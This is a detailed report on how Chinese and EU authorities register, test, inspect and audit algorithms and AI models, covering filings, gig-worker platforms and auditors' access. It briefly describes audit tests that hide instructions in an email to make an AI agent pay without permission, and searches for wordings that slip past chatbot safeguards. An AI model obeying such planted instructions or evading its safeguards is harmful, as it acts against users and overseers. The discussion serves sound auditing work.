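|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May and June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| Total | 988 | 598 |

The CAC publishes only the services that passed, not the number that applied, so it isn't possible to work out how many failed. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again. Some companies may keep trying for a long time or give up, but the list doesn't show either outcome.

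Outside estimates give little indication of how often models fail the tests. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have intended to offer them to the public. Calculating a useful failure rate would require the number of applications, the number of test rounds each one took and the number withdrawn. Those figures would also allow outsiders to judge whether the tests had become stricter or easier over time.

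### Registration or licence

Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about whether this filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports, citing lawyers, that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with the local CAC office and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, co-author of the registry study, argues that regulators have treated the process more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that the model is safe. The disagreement also matters outside China because, if Sheehan is right, the Chinese government has a working system for keeping a model off the market and could use it against dangers other than forbidden speech.

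The legal texts support Zhang's view, because the 2023 measures refer back to the 2022 rules, under which a company may file after launch and needs only complete paperwork. But the lawyers interviewed said that the authorities test the model before launch and can delay the filing until the company has changed it, which supports Sheehan's view. Bit Wise concludes that regulators can block a public generative product they are not satisfied with.

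More recent evidence supports this. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down public AI services that have not completed the filing, particularly those with many users or illegal content. App stores must check compliance before they list a service, so an unfiled chatbot may never reach users. In July 2026, *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That total doesn't show how many were merely unfiled, so it is weaker evidence on this point than the app store checks.

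The filing therefore works as a licence for a company that offers its own model to the public. Zhang's description still fits the recommendation algorithms, and probably most applications that run on a filed model. Some of the disagreement may arise because the lawyers' clients went through different procedures. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC could not keep up with the filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies. Local regulators registered 330 applications in 2025, which is consistent with that promise.

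A licensing requirement that exists only in practice can be worse for the applicant than one set out in law. A formal refusal comes with reasons that the company can contest and its competitors can study. If the CAC instead keeps asking the company to adjust its model, there is no formal refusal to contest or study.

### Companion services

In 2026 the authorities added an assessment for chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reports that five departments, including the CAC, issued the interim measures, which took effect on 15 July. Under Article 22, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC when:

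- it launches a human-like service or adds such functions to an existing one;
- new technology changes the service significantly;
- the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- a risk arises that could affect national security or the public interest;
- the authorities specify another reason.

The provincial CAC then shares the report with other departments. Chambers describes an assessment by the CAC that begins at one million users. In the translated article, however, the provider conducts the assessment, and a launch triggers it regardless of the number of users. The article doesn't require the provider to wait for approval of the report, but the general filing for generative services may still delay the launch.

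The measures also change what an assessor has to look for. Under GB/T 45654-2025, assessors judge answers one at a time, but an AI companion can harm a user over months of polite conversation. A December 2025 draft, which the news site Huanqiu published, would have required the assessment to cover how long people use the service, their ages, how the provider recognises users at high risk and when a human takes over. The final list may differ, but such a service would be hard to assess without this information.

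Several of the new duties are easy to turn into audit criteria. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and need a guardian's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with comfort and encourage them to seek help. If somebody's life, health or property is in serious danger, it must intervene more actively and, if necessary, notify a guardian or emergency contact. An assessor could write like a 13-year-old girl and ask the chatbot to be her boyfriend. They could also type "I want to stop" and see whether the companion ends the conversation, since Article 19 forbids it to keep the user talking.

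It is much harder to use invented accounts to establish whether a provider recognises users in danger. That requires real conversations, which raise privacy problems, and someone qualified to judge which users were at risk. 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures in their journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable people by too few characteristics. They want the law to take users' mental state into account and to introduce a risk test at the outset.

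Two of China's largest chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, were due to close their personalised agents on the day the measures took effect. An observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suspected that compliance and weak commercial prospects were both behind the closures. Doubao's only stated reason was a "product adjustment". If the new duties contributed, they helped remove two services without any regulator having to reject an assessment.

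### AI agents

The 2026 policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a trip or moving files, has so far added much less. The CAC and two other departments issued it on 8 May as implementation opinions, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full. In an interview translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official named the risks as leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

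Paragraph 11 of the opinions divides agents by where they operate. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the responsible regulator are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms and the industry. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, medicine and government to face the strictest checks. That is plausible, but the opinions are a policy document and don't list the sensitive sectors, set a pass mark or create a form for companies to submit. An agent that generates text for the public presumably still needs the ordinary generative filing.

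That filing would miss much of what can go wrong. An agent could answer all 2,000 test questions correctly and still pay the wrong invoice. The opinions offer a starting point for a better test, because they distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make alone. An assessor could ask the provider to sort every action the agent can take into these categories. The assessor would then try, in a test environment, to make the agent pay without permission, for example by hiding an instruction in an email it has to read.

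In July the national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) records. In September TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), with an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The preface presents the framework as a way to build consensus on good practice, so it may supply audit criteria but does not add a filing requirement.

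## Reviewing and inspecting algorithms already in use in China

A test before launch shows only how an algorithm behaved at the time. A food delivery platform, for example, uses software to decide which rider gets an order, how long the rider has to deliver it and how much the rider earns, and the platform can change all three overnight. China has four main instruments for checking systems that are already running.

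| Instrument | Who acts | What they examine | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review under the 2022 rules | The provider; regulators can add their own assessment | Mechanisms, models, data and outcomes | Corrections; a warning or fine for a provider that neglects the review |
| Compliance audit of personal information | The company's own staff or a professional firm; always a firm if the authorities order the audit | Whether the company handles personal information lawfully | Corrections; for an ordered audit, a report to the authorities |
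| Campaign | The CAC, its local offices and other departments | The practices the campaign targets | Self-inspection and public pledges; penalties for serious violations |
| Police inspection | The police | Network, data and information security | An order to correct, a warning letter or a penalty |

### Reviews by the provider

Article 8 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms requires providers to regularly review their algorithms' mechanisms, models, data and outcomes. It applies to all recommendation services, including those that don't have to file. In DigiChina's translation, it also bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

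For a delivery platform, the mechanism might be the procedure for assigning orders, while a model predicts how long each trip will take. The data are the records of past trips, and the outcomes include late deliveries, hourly pay and accidents. If riders speed up to avoid fines for lateness, the records show shorter trips, and a model trained on them gives the next riders less time. A reviewer who looked only at the code would find nothing wrong, because the software works as designed, but one who also checked the accident figures might find the problem.

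Article 8 doesn't define "regularly" or require a particular method, an independent reviewer or a written report, so a provider could hold one meeting a year and claim to comply. An inspector who wants proof of a serious review should ask for its date, the version of the model, the figures the reviewers examined and any changes that resulted.

Under Article 28, the CAC itself can assess an algorithm's security, together with the telecoms, police and market regulators. They can propose corrections and set a deadline for making them. The provider must keep network records and give the inspectors the "necessary" technical and data support. The article doesn't mention source code or model parameters, so inspectors and companies could disagree about whether that support includes them.

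A provider that neglects its Article 8 review risks the same penalties, including a fine, as one that fails to file. But the rules set no fine for violating workers' rights, price discrimination or refusing to cooperate with an inspection, because Article 32 leaves these to other laws. An inspector who finds that a dispatch algorithm denies riders their rest therefore has to use another law, such as labour law, to impose a penalty.

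Ethics committees are a newer internal check. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued measures on them on 3 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the measures. Companies, universities and research institutions that work on AI must set up a committee to review projects that may pose ethical risks. A project leader who has no suitable committee applies to an outside service centre instead. The application describes the algorithm, the data sources and the risks, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. It considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. To assess fairness, the committee must check whether the project has safeguards against "algorithmic exploitation", which could include a dispatch system that overworks riders.

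The committee normally reviews an approved project again within 12 months. Some projects, such as models that can influence public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts, and the committee must then follow up about every six months. Article 26 allows an exception to the expert review where filing or approval rules already include ethical requirements, so many public chatbots may never need that review. Geopolitechs describes mandatory audits of ride-hailing and delivery algorithms in its introduction, but the articles it translates do not require them.

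### The compliance audit of personal information

The closest Chinese counterpart to a third-party audit is the personal information compliance audit, which the CAC's measures have governed since 1 May 2025. According to Hao's (2025) translation, *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits*, a company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must complete an audit at least every two years. If the two years run from the day the measures took effect, the first of these audits are due by the end of April 2027. Smaller companies must also conduct audits regularly, but the measures set no interval for them. An earlier draft, which AppInChina also translated, was much stricter, requiring an audit every year from companies with data on more than 1 million people and every two years from all others.

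A company can assign its regular audit to its own staff, and the measures don't require it to submit or publish the report. The authorities can inspect how companies carry out these audits, however. They can also order a company to hire a professional firm in three situations:

- the company's handling of personal information involves major risks, for example because it lacks serious security measures;
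- it may infringe the rights of many people;
- an incident exposes, alters or destroys the data of more than 1 million people, or the sensitive data of more than 100,000.

If a delivery platform leaks the movements of 150,000 riders, the CAC may order an audit, because the guidelines attached to the measures count a person's whereabouts as sensitive. The platform selects a firm in line with the CAC's requirements, pays it and gives it the support it needs. The head of the firm and the lead auditor sign the report, and the platform submits it to the CAC. After correcting the problems, the platform has 15 working days to report on the corrections. The authorities may not repeatedly order audits over the same incident.

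The firm needs suitable staff, premises and funds. The measures encourage certification but don't require it. The firm may not subcontract the audit, although DSA auditors may. Neither a firm, including its affiliates, nor a lead auditor can audit the same company more than three times in a row. If audits take place every two years, the minimum frequency, this limit allows about six years, compared with ten under the DSA.

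The measures require auditors to be impartial but, unlike the DSA, don't bar firms that have recently sold the client related services. A consultancy could therefore audit a data system it helped design. As a further safeguard, large platforms must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the audits.

Small companies have a simpler self-inspection form, translated in Han Kun's *Checklist for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits for Small-Scale Personal Information Processors* (2026). In the Chinese version on a Ministry of Commerce website, the company ticks "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable" for each item and describes any corrections. These are only the company's own claims, so a customer or inspector should ask for supporting records.

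### What the audit covers in automated decisions

The guidelines have a separate item on automated decision-making. The table pairs its main points with evidence an auditor could collect at a ride-hailing or delivery platform.

| Point to examine | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Did people know beforehand which kinds of automated processing would affect them, and how? | Notices in the app, with their dates |
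| Did the company assess the effects on personal information beforehand? | An assessment dated before the launch |
| Can users easily refuse automated decisions that affect them greatly, and does the company have to explain such decisions? | A trial refusal and a sample of explanations |
| Do recommendations and marketing come with an option that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse? | The switch in the app and the list of inputs behind it |
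| Does the company prevent unreasonable differences in prices or terms based on customers' habits? | Prices for matched customers who request the same trip |
| Are the decisions transparent and the results fair? | Depends on the measure of fairness that the auditor chooses |

Auditors can easily check notices and switches, but fairness is much harder to check because the guidelines don't define a fair result or an unreasonable difference. For example, a ride-hailing app might charge regular customers 31 yuan and new customers 28 yuan for the same trip. The company may call the difference a welcome discount, while a regular customer may call it a penalty for loyalty. The auditor has to decide how large a discount is reasonable and how long a customer counts as new, and should state both limits in the report.

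The audit also covers only the handling of personal information. A platform that gives every rider too little time treats them all alike and may still use their data lawfully, so it could pass the audit without changing its deadlines.

### Police inspection

The police have had their own rules for inspecting internet companies since 2018, and new measures replaced the original ones on 1 October 2026. Mok (2026) reports in *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security* that the new measures cover companies' duties on network, data and information security. The Ministry of Public Security summarised the 23 articles in *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026). Its consultation draft contains more detail on the methods, though the final text may differ.

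- **Online:** The police patrol a service over the internet. The draft mentions scans for security flaws and tests of how well a company reviews content. The police would have to announce the time and scope of a content test beforehand, so a company could put extra moderators on duty that day.
- **Remote:** The police probe a system for weaknesses or try to break into it. Only police forces at the level of a large city or above may organise this. The draft excludes critical infrastructure from these tests and forbids the police to disrupt the company's operations.
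- **On-site:** The police visit the company. They must first inform the CAC and the regulator of the industry concerned, and should inspect jointly with them where possible.

Depending on what they find, the police can demand corrections, send a warning letter or impose a penalty. They may also commission technical firms to help with an inspection. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

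It is unclear how much the measures add on algorithms. MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reports that they bring algorithms more explicitly under inspection, but the ministry's summary doesn't mention algorithms. Article 28 of the 2022 rules already allowed the police to take part in assessments. The methods in the new measures are useful for finding out whether an intruder could tamper with a dispatch system or whether a platform fails to remove illegal posts, but they are poorly suited to judging whether riders earn enough.

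### Campaigns and the negative list

In a campaign, the authorities demand changes from a whole industry at once. From November 2024 to February 2025, the CAC and three ministries targeted common problems with platform algorithms, including feeds that narrow what users see, manipulated trending lists, price discrimination and delivery deadlines that push riders to hurry. Companies first inspected themselves, and regulators then checked the results.

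The authorities have continued to work on the algorithms that manage workers. In September 2026 Zhao Shitang, a deputy head of the Communist Party's Central Social Work Department, said that the department and others had dealt with eight major platforms in 2025 and extended the work to 25 in 2026. He said that order assignment and pricing transparency had improved, but *中央社会工作部* (2026), Science and Technology Daily's report of his remarks, gives no figures for either.

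In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of practices that platforms should avoid. It covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing. On 3 February the CAC called in the platforms and demanded that they start applying the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). Local regulators then had major platforms inspect themselves and correct the problems they found.

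The CAC published its first results on 8 May. According to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), major companies including Meituan, Taobao's instant shopping service, JD.com and the ride-hailing company Didi had introduced 63 improvements. Several platforms promised not to assign orders based on a worker's gender, age or record of accepting orders. They also promised not to charge customers different prices for the same purchase because of their browsing history or spending power. Delivery windows had become more flexible, and fines for late deliveries had largely disappeared.

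All of these results come from the CAC or the companies themselves. The figure of 63 is the number of changes that companies introduced and does not measure their effects. The promise about prices does not show what customers were charged, and Xinhua mentions no test in which matched customers requested the same service.

The CAC's criticisms are more credible, because it had little reason to invent them. It acknowledged that some platforms corrected problems selectively or refused to act until their competitors did. Waiting for competitors is understandable, because a platform that gives riders ten more minutes has to promise slower deliveries and may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. This is a good argument for changing the rules across the industry, but it also means that regulators have to check every large platform. The CAC promised special inspections "when necessary" and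 penalties for serious violations.

It is also doubtful how much of the change the negative list caused. Meituan had been testing alternatives to late fines since 2022 and announced in August 2025, months before the list appeared, that it would abolish the fines by the end of the year. Earlier pressure from regulators may have contributed, since seven departments told platforms in 2021 to relax delivery times and not to use the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders.

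### Agreements on delivery work

In April 2026 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued guidelines on protecting gig workers. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for regular audits, safety assessments and strict filing of algorithms. Platforms must also consult trade unions and workers' representatives on pay, pricing and the estimated time for each task. Caixin does not report who should carry out the audits or by what criteria.

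The consultations have produced more specific commitments. In March the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the country's only legal union organisation, issued trial guidance with the labour ministry and two business associations on how to negotiate over algorithms and work rules. By 10 November, 18 major platforms in freight, ride-hailing, delivery and express parcels had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, according to Yicai's *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (2026).

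Yan Tian, a labour law scholar at Peking University, told Yicai that unions organised by industry had made the talks possible, because workers on any one platform are too scattered and change jobs too often. He considers the focus on algorithms the main innovation, since platforms had to disclose and explain them to some extent. But the federation answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders wanted these agreements, so the signatures of all 18 companies are weak evidence that the unions bargained hard.

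The agreements could still be useful to an auditor, because some of their promises are far more concrete than the law. These examples come from Yicai and from Beijing Business Today's *平台企业完成劳动规则和算法协商重要调整* (2026).

| Company | Promise | What an auditor would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Huolala (freight) | Reduce its overall commission to about 9% | Do some drivers pay far more than the average? |
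| Didi and T3 (ride-hailing) | Include the local hourly minimum wage in the agreement | Does an hour include the time spent waiting for passengers? |
| SF (express parcels) | Announce major changes to income-related rules, such as those on dispatch and pricing, 30 days in advance | Which changes are major, and did the software change before the notice? |
| T3 | Report the outcome of a driver's appeal within 72 hours | Did a person examine the case? |
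| Meituan and Taobao (food delivery) | Abolish fines for late deliveries | What does a late delivery cost the rider now? |

Whether a company keeps its promise on minimum pay can depend on how an hour is defined. Suppose a driver is logged in for ten hours, spends six of them on trips and earns 180 yuan. That is 30 yuan per hour on trips but only 18 yuan per hour logged in. If the local minimum is 25 yuan, the platform meets it only when trip time alone is counted.

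Late deliveries can still cost riders money. Meituan replaced its fines with a points system. Riders who are often late and score too low must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. Taobao's part-time riders start with 70 points, receive a reward above 75, and lose up to two points for a late delivery. A rider with 76 points could lose the reward after one late delivery. Taobao excludes delays caused by bad weather or illness, and a points system may well be gentler than fines, but an auditor would have to compare what riders lost under each system before concluding that they were better off. The auditor should also check whether the points affect who gets the best orders.

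### What would show that pay or delivery times changed

The few published figures on outcomes are difficult to interpret. China's market regulator reported that the rate at which Meituan penalised its riders fell by 51.67 per cent in 2022. That could be a fall from 10 per cent of orders to 4.8, or from 1 per cent to 0.5. It also doesn't show whether riders earned more, since a platform can reduce its fines while also reducing the fees it pays them.

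A better measure of pay is what riders keep for each hour they are available:

net hourly pay = (fees + bonuses − deductions − the rider's own costs) ÷ hours logged in

Suppose a rider completes four orders an hour at 5 yuan each and loses an average of 1 yuan an hour in fines for late deliveries. Ignoring bonuses and costs, the rider earns 19 yuan an hour. If the platform abolishes the fines but lowers the fee to 4.60 yuan, the rider earns 18.40 yuan. The platform could truthfully announce that it had ended late fines, even though pay had fallen by about 3 per cent.

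Auditors need to take the same care with delivery times. Some cities have introduced a pause in the delivery clock while riders wait at red lights, and China.com.cn (2026) reported in August that Beijing and Shanghai were exploring the idea. Suppose a rider has 30 minutes for a delivery and takes 33, including four at red lights. With the pause, the clock shows 29 minutes and the delivery is on time. But if the platform also shortens the limit to 26 minutes, the same delivery is three minutes late. An auditor should therefore compare the total time riders have on similar routes, including any pauses, as well as the share of deliveries that the platform counts as on time.

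To find out whether a new rule caused a change, the auditor also needs a comparison with places where the rule didn't yet apply. Meituan began a trial without late fines in Quanzhou in December 2024, about a year before it was due to abolish the fines everywhere. If, for example, net hourly pay rose from 20 to 21.50 yuan in Quanzhou and from 20 to 21 yuan in similar cities that still had fines, the trial may have added 0.50 yuan. A new competitor in Quanzhou could also explain the difference, so results from several trial cities would be more convincing. Meituan said the effects on customers and riders were generally stable during the trials, but that is the company's own judgement.

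For these calculations, the auditor needs each order's distance, time limit, actual delivery time, fee and any deductions, and the hours each rider was logged in. Averages alone could hide losses among part-time riders or in smaller cities. The platforms hold most of this data, and regulators can demand it under Article 28. Riders can see their own orders and earnings in the app, so an auditor could ask a random sample of them for screenshots and check these against the platform's records.

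## Choosing the access an audit needs

An auditor needs a delivery platform's order records to work out what riders earn, but only a phone to check whether an app lets users switch feeds. Auditors should therefore decide which claims to test before they negotiate access. If they start from the access the provider offers, they may test only the claims the provider is willing to have tested.

### The ladder of access

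The levels in this table run roughly from the easiest to obtain to the hardest.

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | What the company intended, who approved it and when | Whether the system works as described |
| The public interface | What a user sees and can do | What other users see, and why |
| A programming interface (API) with high query limits | How the output changes across thousands of controlled inputs | Whether people who use the app get the same output |
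| Logs and outcome data | What the system did to real people | What caused it, and anything the company did not record |
| Controlled experiments on the live service | Whether a change to the system changes what users see or do | Effects that take longer to appear than the experiment lasts |
| Source code and configuration | Which inputs the system receives and which rules engineers set | What the model learned from data |
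| Model parameters and internal activity | Whether the model withstands much stronger attacks, and which internal signals affect an answer | What many of those signals mean |
| Training data | Whether the data contain, for instance, the test questions or very few women | What the model learned from them |

The public interface, the API and the CAC's test accounts for chatbots all give black-box access. White-box access covers the parameters and internal activity.

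An auditor can have a higher level of access without the levels below it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access usually excludes the training data. An auditor with the parameters but no logs can study what a chatbot is capable of, but not what it has told users. A company that uses another firm's model may hold the logs, the prompts and the record of an AI agent's actions but not the parameters, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026).

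*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it produces evidence about the actual system. Even auditors with much deeper access need it, since a live chatbot also has hidden instructions and filters that are not in the parameters. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users notice behaviour that controlled tests can miss.

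Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. An auditor testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to guess, with black-box access, which wording might get past the safeguards. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how small changes to the input affect the answer and search systematically for a wording that works. If that search also fails, there is stronger evidence that the safeguards work. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because otherwise nobody can judge how strong the evidence is when an audit finds no problems.

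Live experiments raise an ethical problem as well as a practical one. An auditor can ask the video app to show fewer sad videos to a random half of its teenage users, but could hardly justify asking it to show them more sad videos to see whether they feel worse.

### Matching claims to access

| Claim | Least access that can test it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Users can switch feeds in one click" | The public interface | Documents may describe a design that some users never received |
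| "We assessed the risks before launch" | Dated documents | Nothing in the app shows when an assessment took place |
| "The opt-out removes profiling" | Configuration and logs | The feed may look impersonal while the company continues to build a profile |
| "Two groups are treated alike" | An API for matched test cases; outcome data for real decisions | A few trials by hand cannot separate bias from chance |
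| "The new limit reduced the sad videos teenagers see" | The results of a controlled experiment | Viewing habits also change for other reasons, such as holidays |
| "The deployed model is the one assessed" | The files on the live servers, or a cryptographic proof | Two models can agree on every test question and differ elsewhere |
| "The model never saw the test questions in training" | Training data | A high score can come from memory or from ability |
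| "The model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour" | Parameters and internal activity, which may still not settle it | Nobody can try every input |

The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, advises that while a user has the feed without profiling switched on, the provider should also stop collecting and processing data to profile that user. An auditor of the video app could switch a test account to "Popular" on Monday, watch football all week and then ask for the account's internal records. If the app added "football" to the account's list of interests on Thursday, it was still profiling the account, even if "Popular" never showed extra football videos.

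"Treated alike" can also mean different things. A hiring tool may give equal scores to CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and still shortlist fewer women, for example because it marks down career breaks. To detect this, an auditor would need outcome data that includes each applicant's sex.

An auditor can check that the deployed model is the one assessed by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if even one number in the file does. If the parameter file used in the tests and the one that the live servers load have the same hash, the parameters are the same. The auditor must also compare the hidden instructions, filters and settings, because a chatbot with unchanged parameters can behave quite differently under new instructions.

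### Why source code says little about a trained model

The code of a trained model mostly contains instructions to multiply inputs by parameters and add up the results, while the parameters sit in a separate file. Suppose a very simple model scores sad videos for each user like this:

score = a × sad videos watched last week + b × cooking videos watched last week

If training sets a to 0.8 and b to 0, a user who watched ten sad videos gets a score of 8, and the app recommends more of them. If training sets a to 0 instead, the same user gets a score of 0. The code is identical, so an auditor who read it would learn that the model receives the user's watch history, but not whether it recommends sad videos to people who already watch many. Reading a real model's parameters may not reveal this either, because they have no labels like "sad videos".

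Source code is still good evidence of which data enter a model and what happens to its output afterwards. If the company removes all videos about a topic or boosts videos from paying creators, the rule is probably in the code or the configuration. The auditor needs both, since a setting can switch off a rule that the code contains.

### What EU authorities can demand

The table draws on Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* and *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* for the text of the DSA, and on the European Commission's *Article 74* and *Article 92* for the AI Act.

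| Provision | Who can use it | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 40(1) | The Commission and the regulator in the provider's EU base | Data needed to check compliance, for that purpose only |
| DSA Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers, through the regulator | Internal data for studying systemic risks and the measures against them |
| DSA Article 40(12) | Eligible researchers, directly from the provider | Publicly accessible data |
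| DSA Article 69 | The Commission | Inspection of premises and records, with explanations of IT systems and algorithms |
| DSA Article 72 | The Commission | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations |
| AI Act Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Full access to documentation and to training, validation and test data for high-risk systems; source code as a last resort |
| AI Act Article 92 | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Access to general-purpose models, including source code |

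None of these provisions expressly lets an authority order a new experiment on live users. But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which governs vetted researchers' access, lists the results of platforms' own experiments among the data these researchers can request.

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, an authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents haven't settled the question. The article doesn't mention model parameters, so a provider could hand over code that reveals little about the model and dispute a request for the parameters, though authorities also keep their general powers under product safety law. Article 74 will matter little for high-risk systems until the duties for those systems begin in December 2027.

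The powers over general-purpose models are much broader. The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has requested is not enough. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand the model's weights (its main parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators, which prevents the provider from learning the test questions. China's 2022 rules, by comparison, entitle inspectors only to "necessary" technical and data support.

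The AI Office may lack the staff to use these powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also has all the powers of a market surveillance authority for the AI systems it supervises, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*.

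External evaluators that a company hires under the Code of Practice have no such powers. They depend on what the Code calls "appropriate" access, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) translates into three levels. The paper suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability may call for partial access to internals and substantial information about the model. The most thorough level includes white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, in practice, access beyond an API is rare and at the developer's discretion.

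### How researcher access worked in 2026

Researchers who want internal data must apply to a national regulator, which checks the application against seven criteria, including data security and whether the project needs the data. Most applications end up with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. In its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator tells researchers to consider first whether public data would be enough.

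The portal for applications opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) acknowledged that no researcher had yet obtained access. Regulators still had not approved any application by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

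One refusal is public because the applicants described it in *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026). Their team applied on the day the portal opened, seeking data to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included reported content and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused it on 19 February because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved that they were researchers, although they worked full-time at two Dutch universities, because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also applied through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment turned out not to be binding.

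Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for most of this and advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Regulators published much of their guidance only after the team had applied, so later applicants should make fewer formal errors. Small research groups may still struggle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need funding to get through the data application, but can't win that funding without data.

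Even a successful application can take 175 working days, or nearly nine months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, a dispute over changes to the request can add 30, and mediation can add another 65. The regulator can also extend its own deadline in justified cases. A researcher studying a feed that changes daily should therefore ask for past data and the record of changes to the system.

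Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that they may know too little to specify what they need. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help them, but Bruns describes the catalogues as superficial so far. Researchers may also request data that the catalogues do not list. The delegated regulation's examples of data they can request are a better starting point, and include what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and records of changes to moderation systems.

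Public data are easier to get, though access varies by platform. X rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to another entry on Bruns's blog, Snurblog. The Commission has fined X and accepted commitments from AliExpress in cases that included access to public data. Approved researchers may still get incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that the DSA doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible", which leaves platforms room to exclude some formats, accounts or older posts. Before relying on such data, an auditor should take a sample of posts from the app and check how many the research API returns.

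### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Providers have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Competitors could learn how a ranking works, thieves could copy a model's parameters and run it without safeguards, and viewing histories could reveal a user's health or politics. These reasons mostly justify controlling access rather than refusing it. Under the delegated regulation, commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. If a platform objects that access would create a serious vulnerability, the regulator must consider how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Bruns reports the complaint that platforms call data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling such data to customers.

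In a **secure room**, the auditor works on a protected computer system and takes out only the results. Under the delegated regulation, each researcher needs a personal login that opens only the approved data, and the operator must log all access and provide enough computing power for the project. A similar room, without an internet connection, could hold a model's parameters. The main disadvantage is that other researchers cannot easily check the work because, as Goanta and Iamnitchi point out, the team may not share the data.

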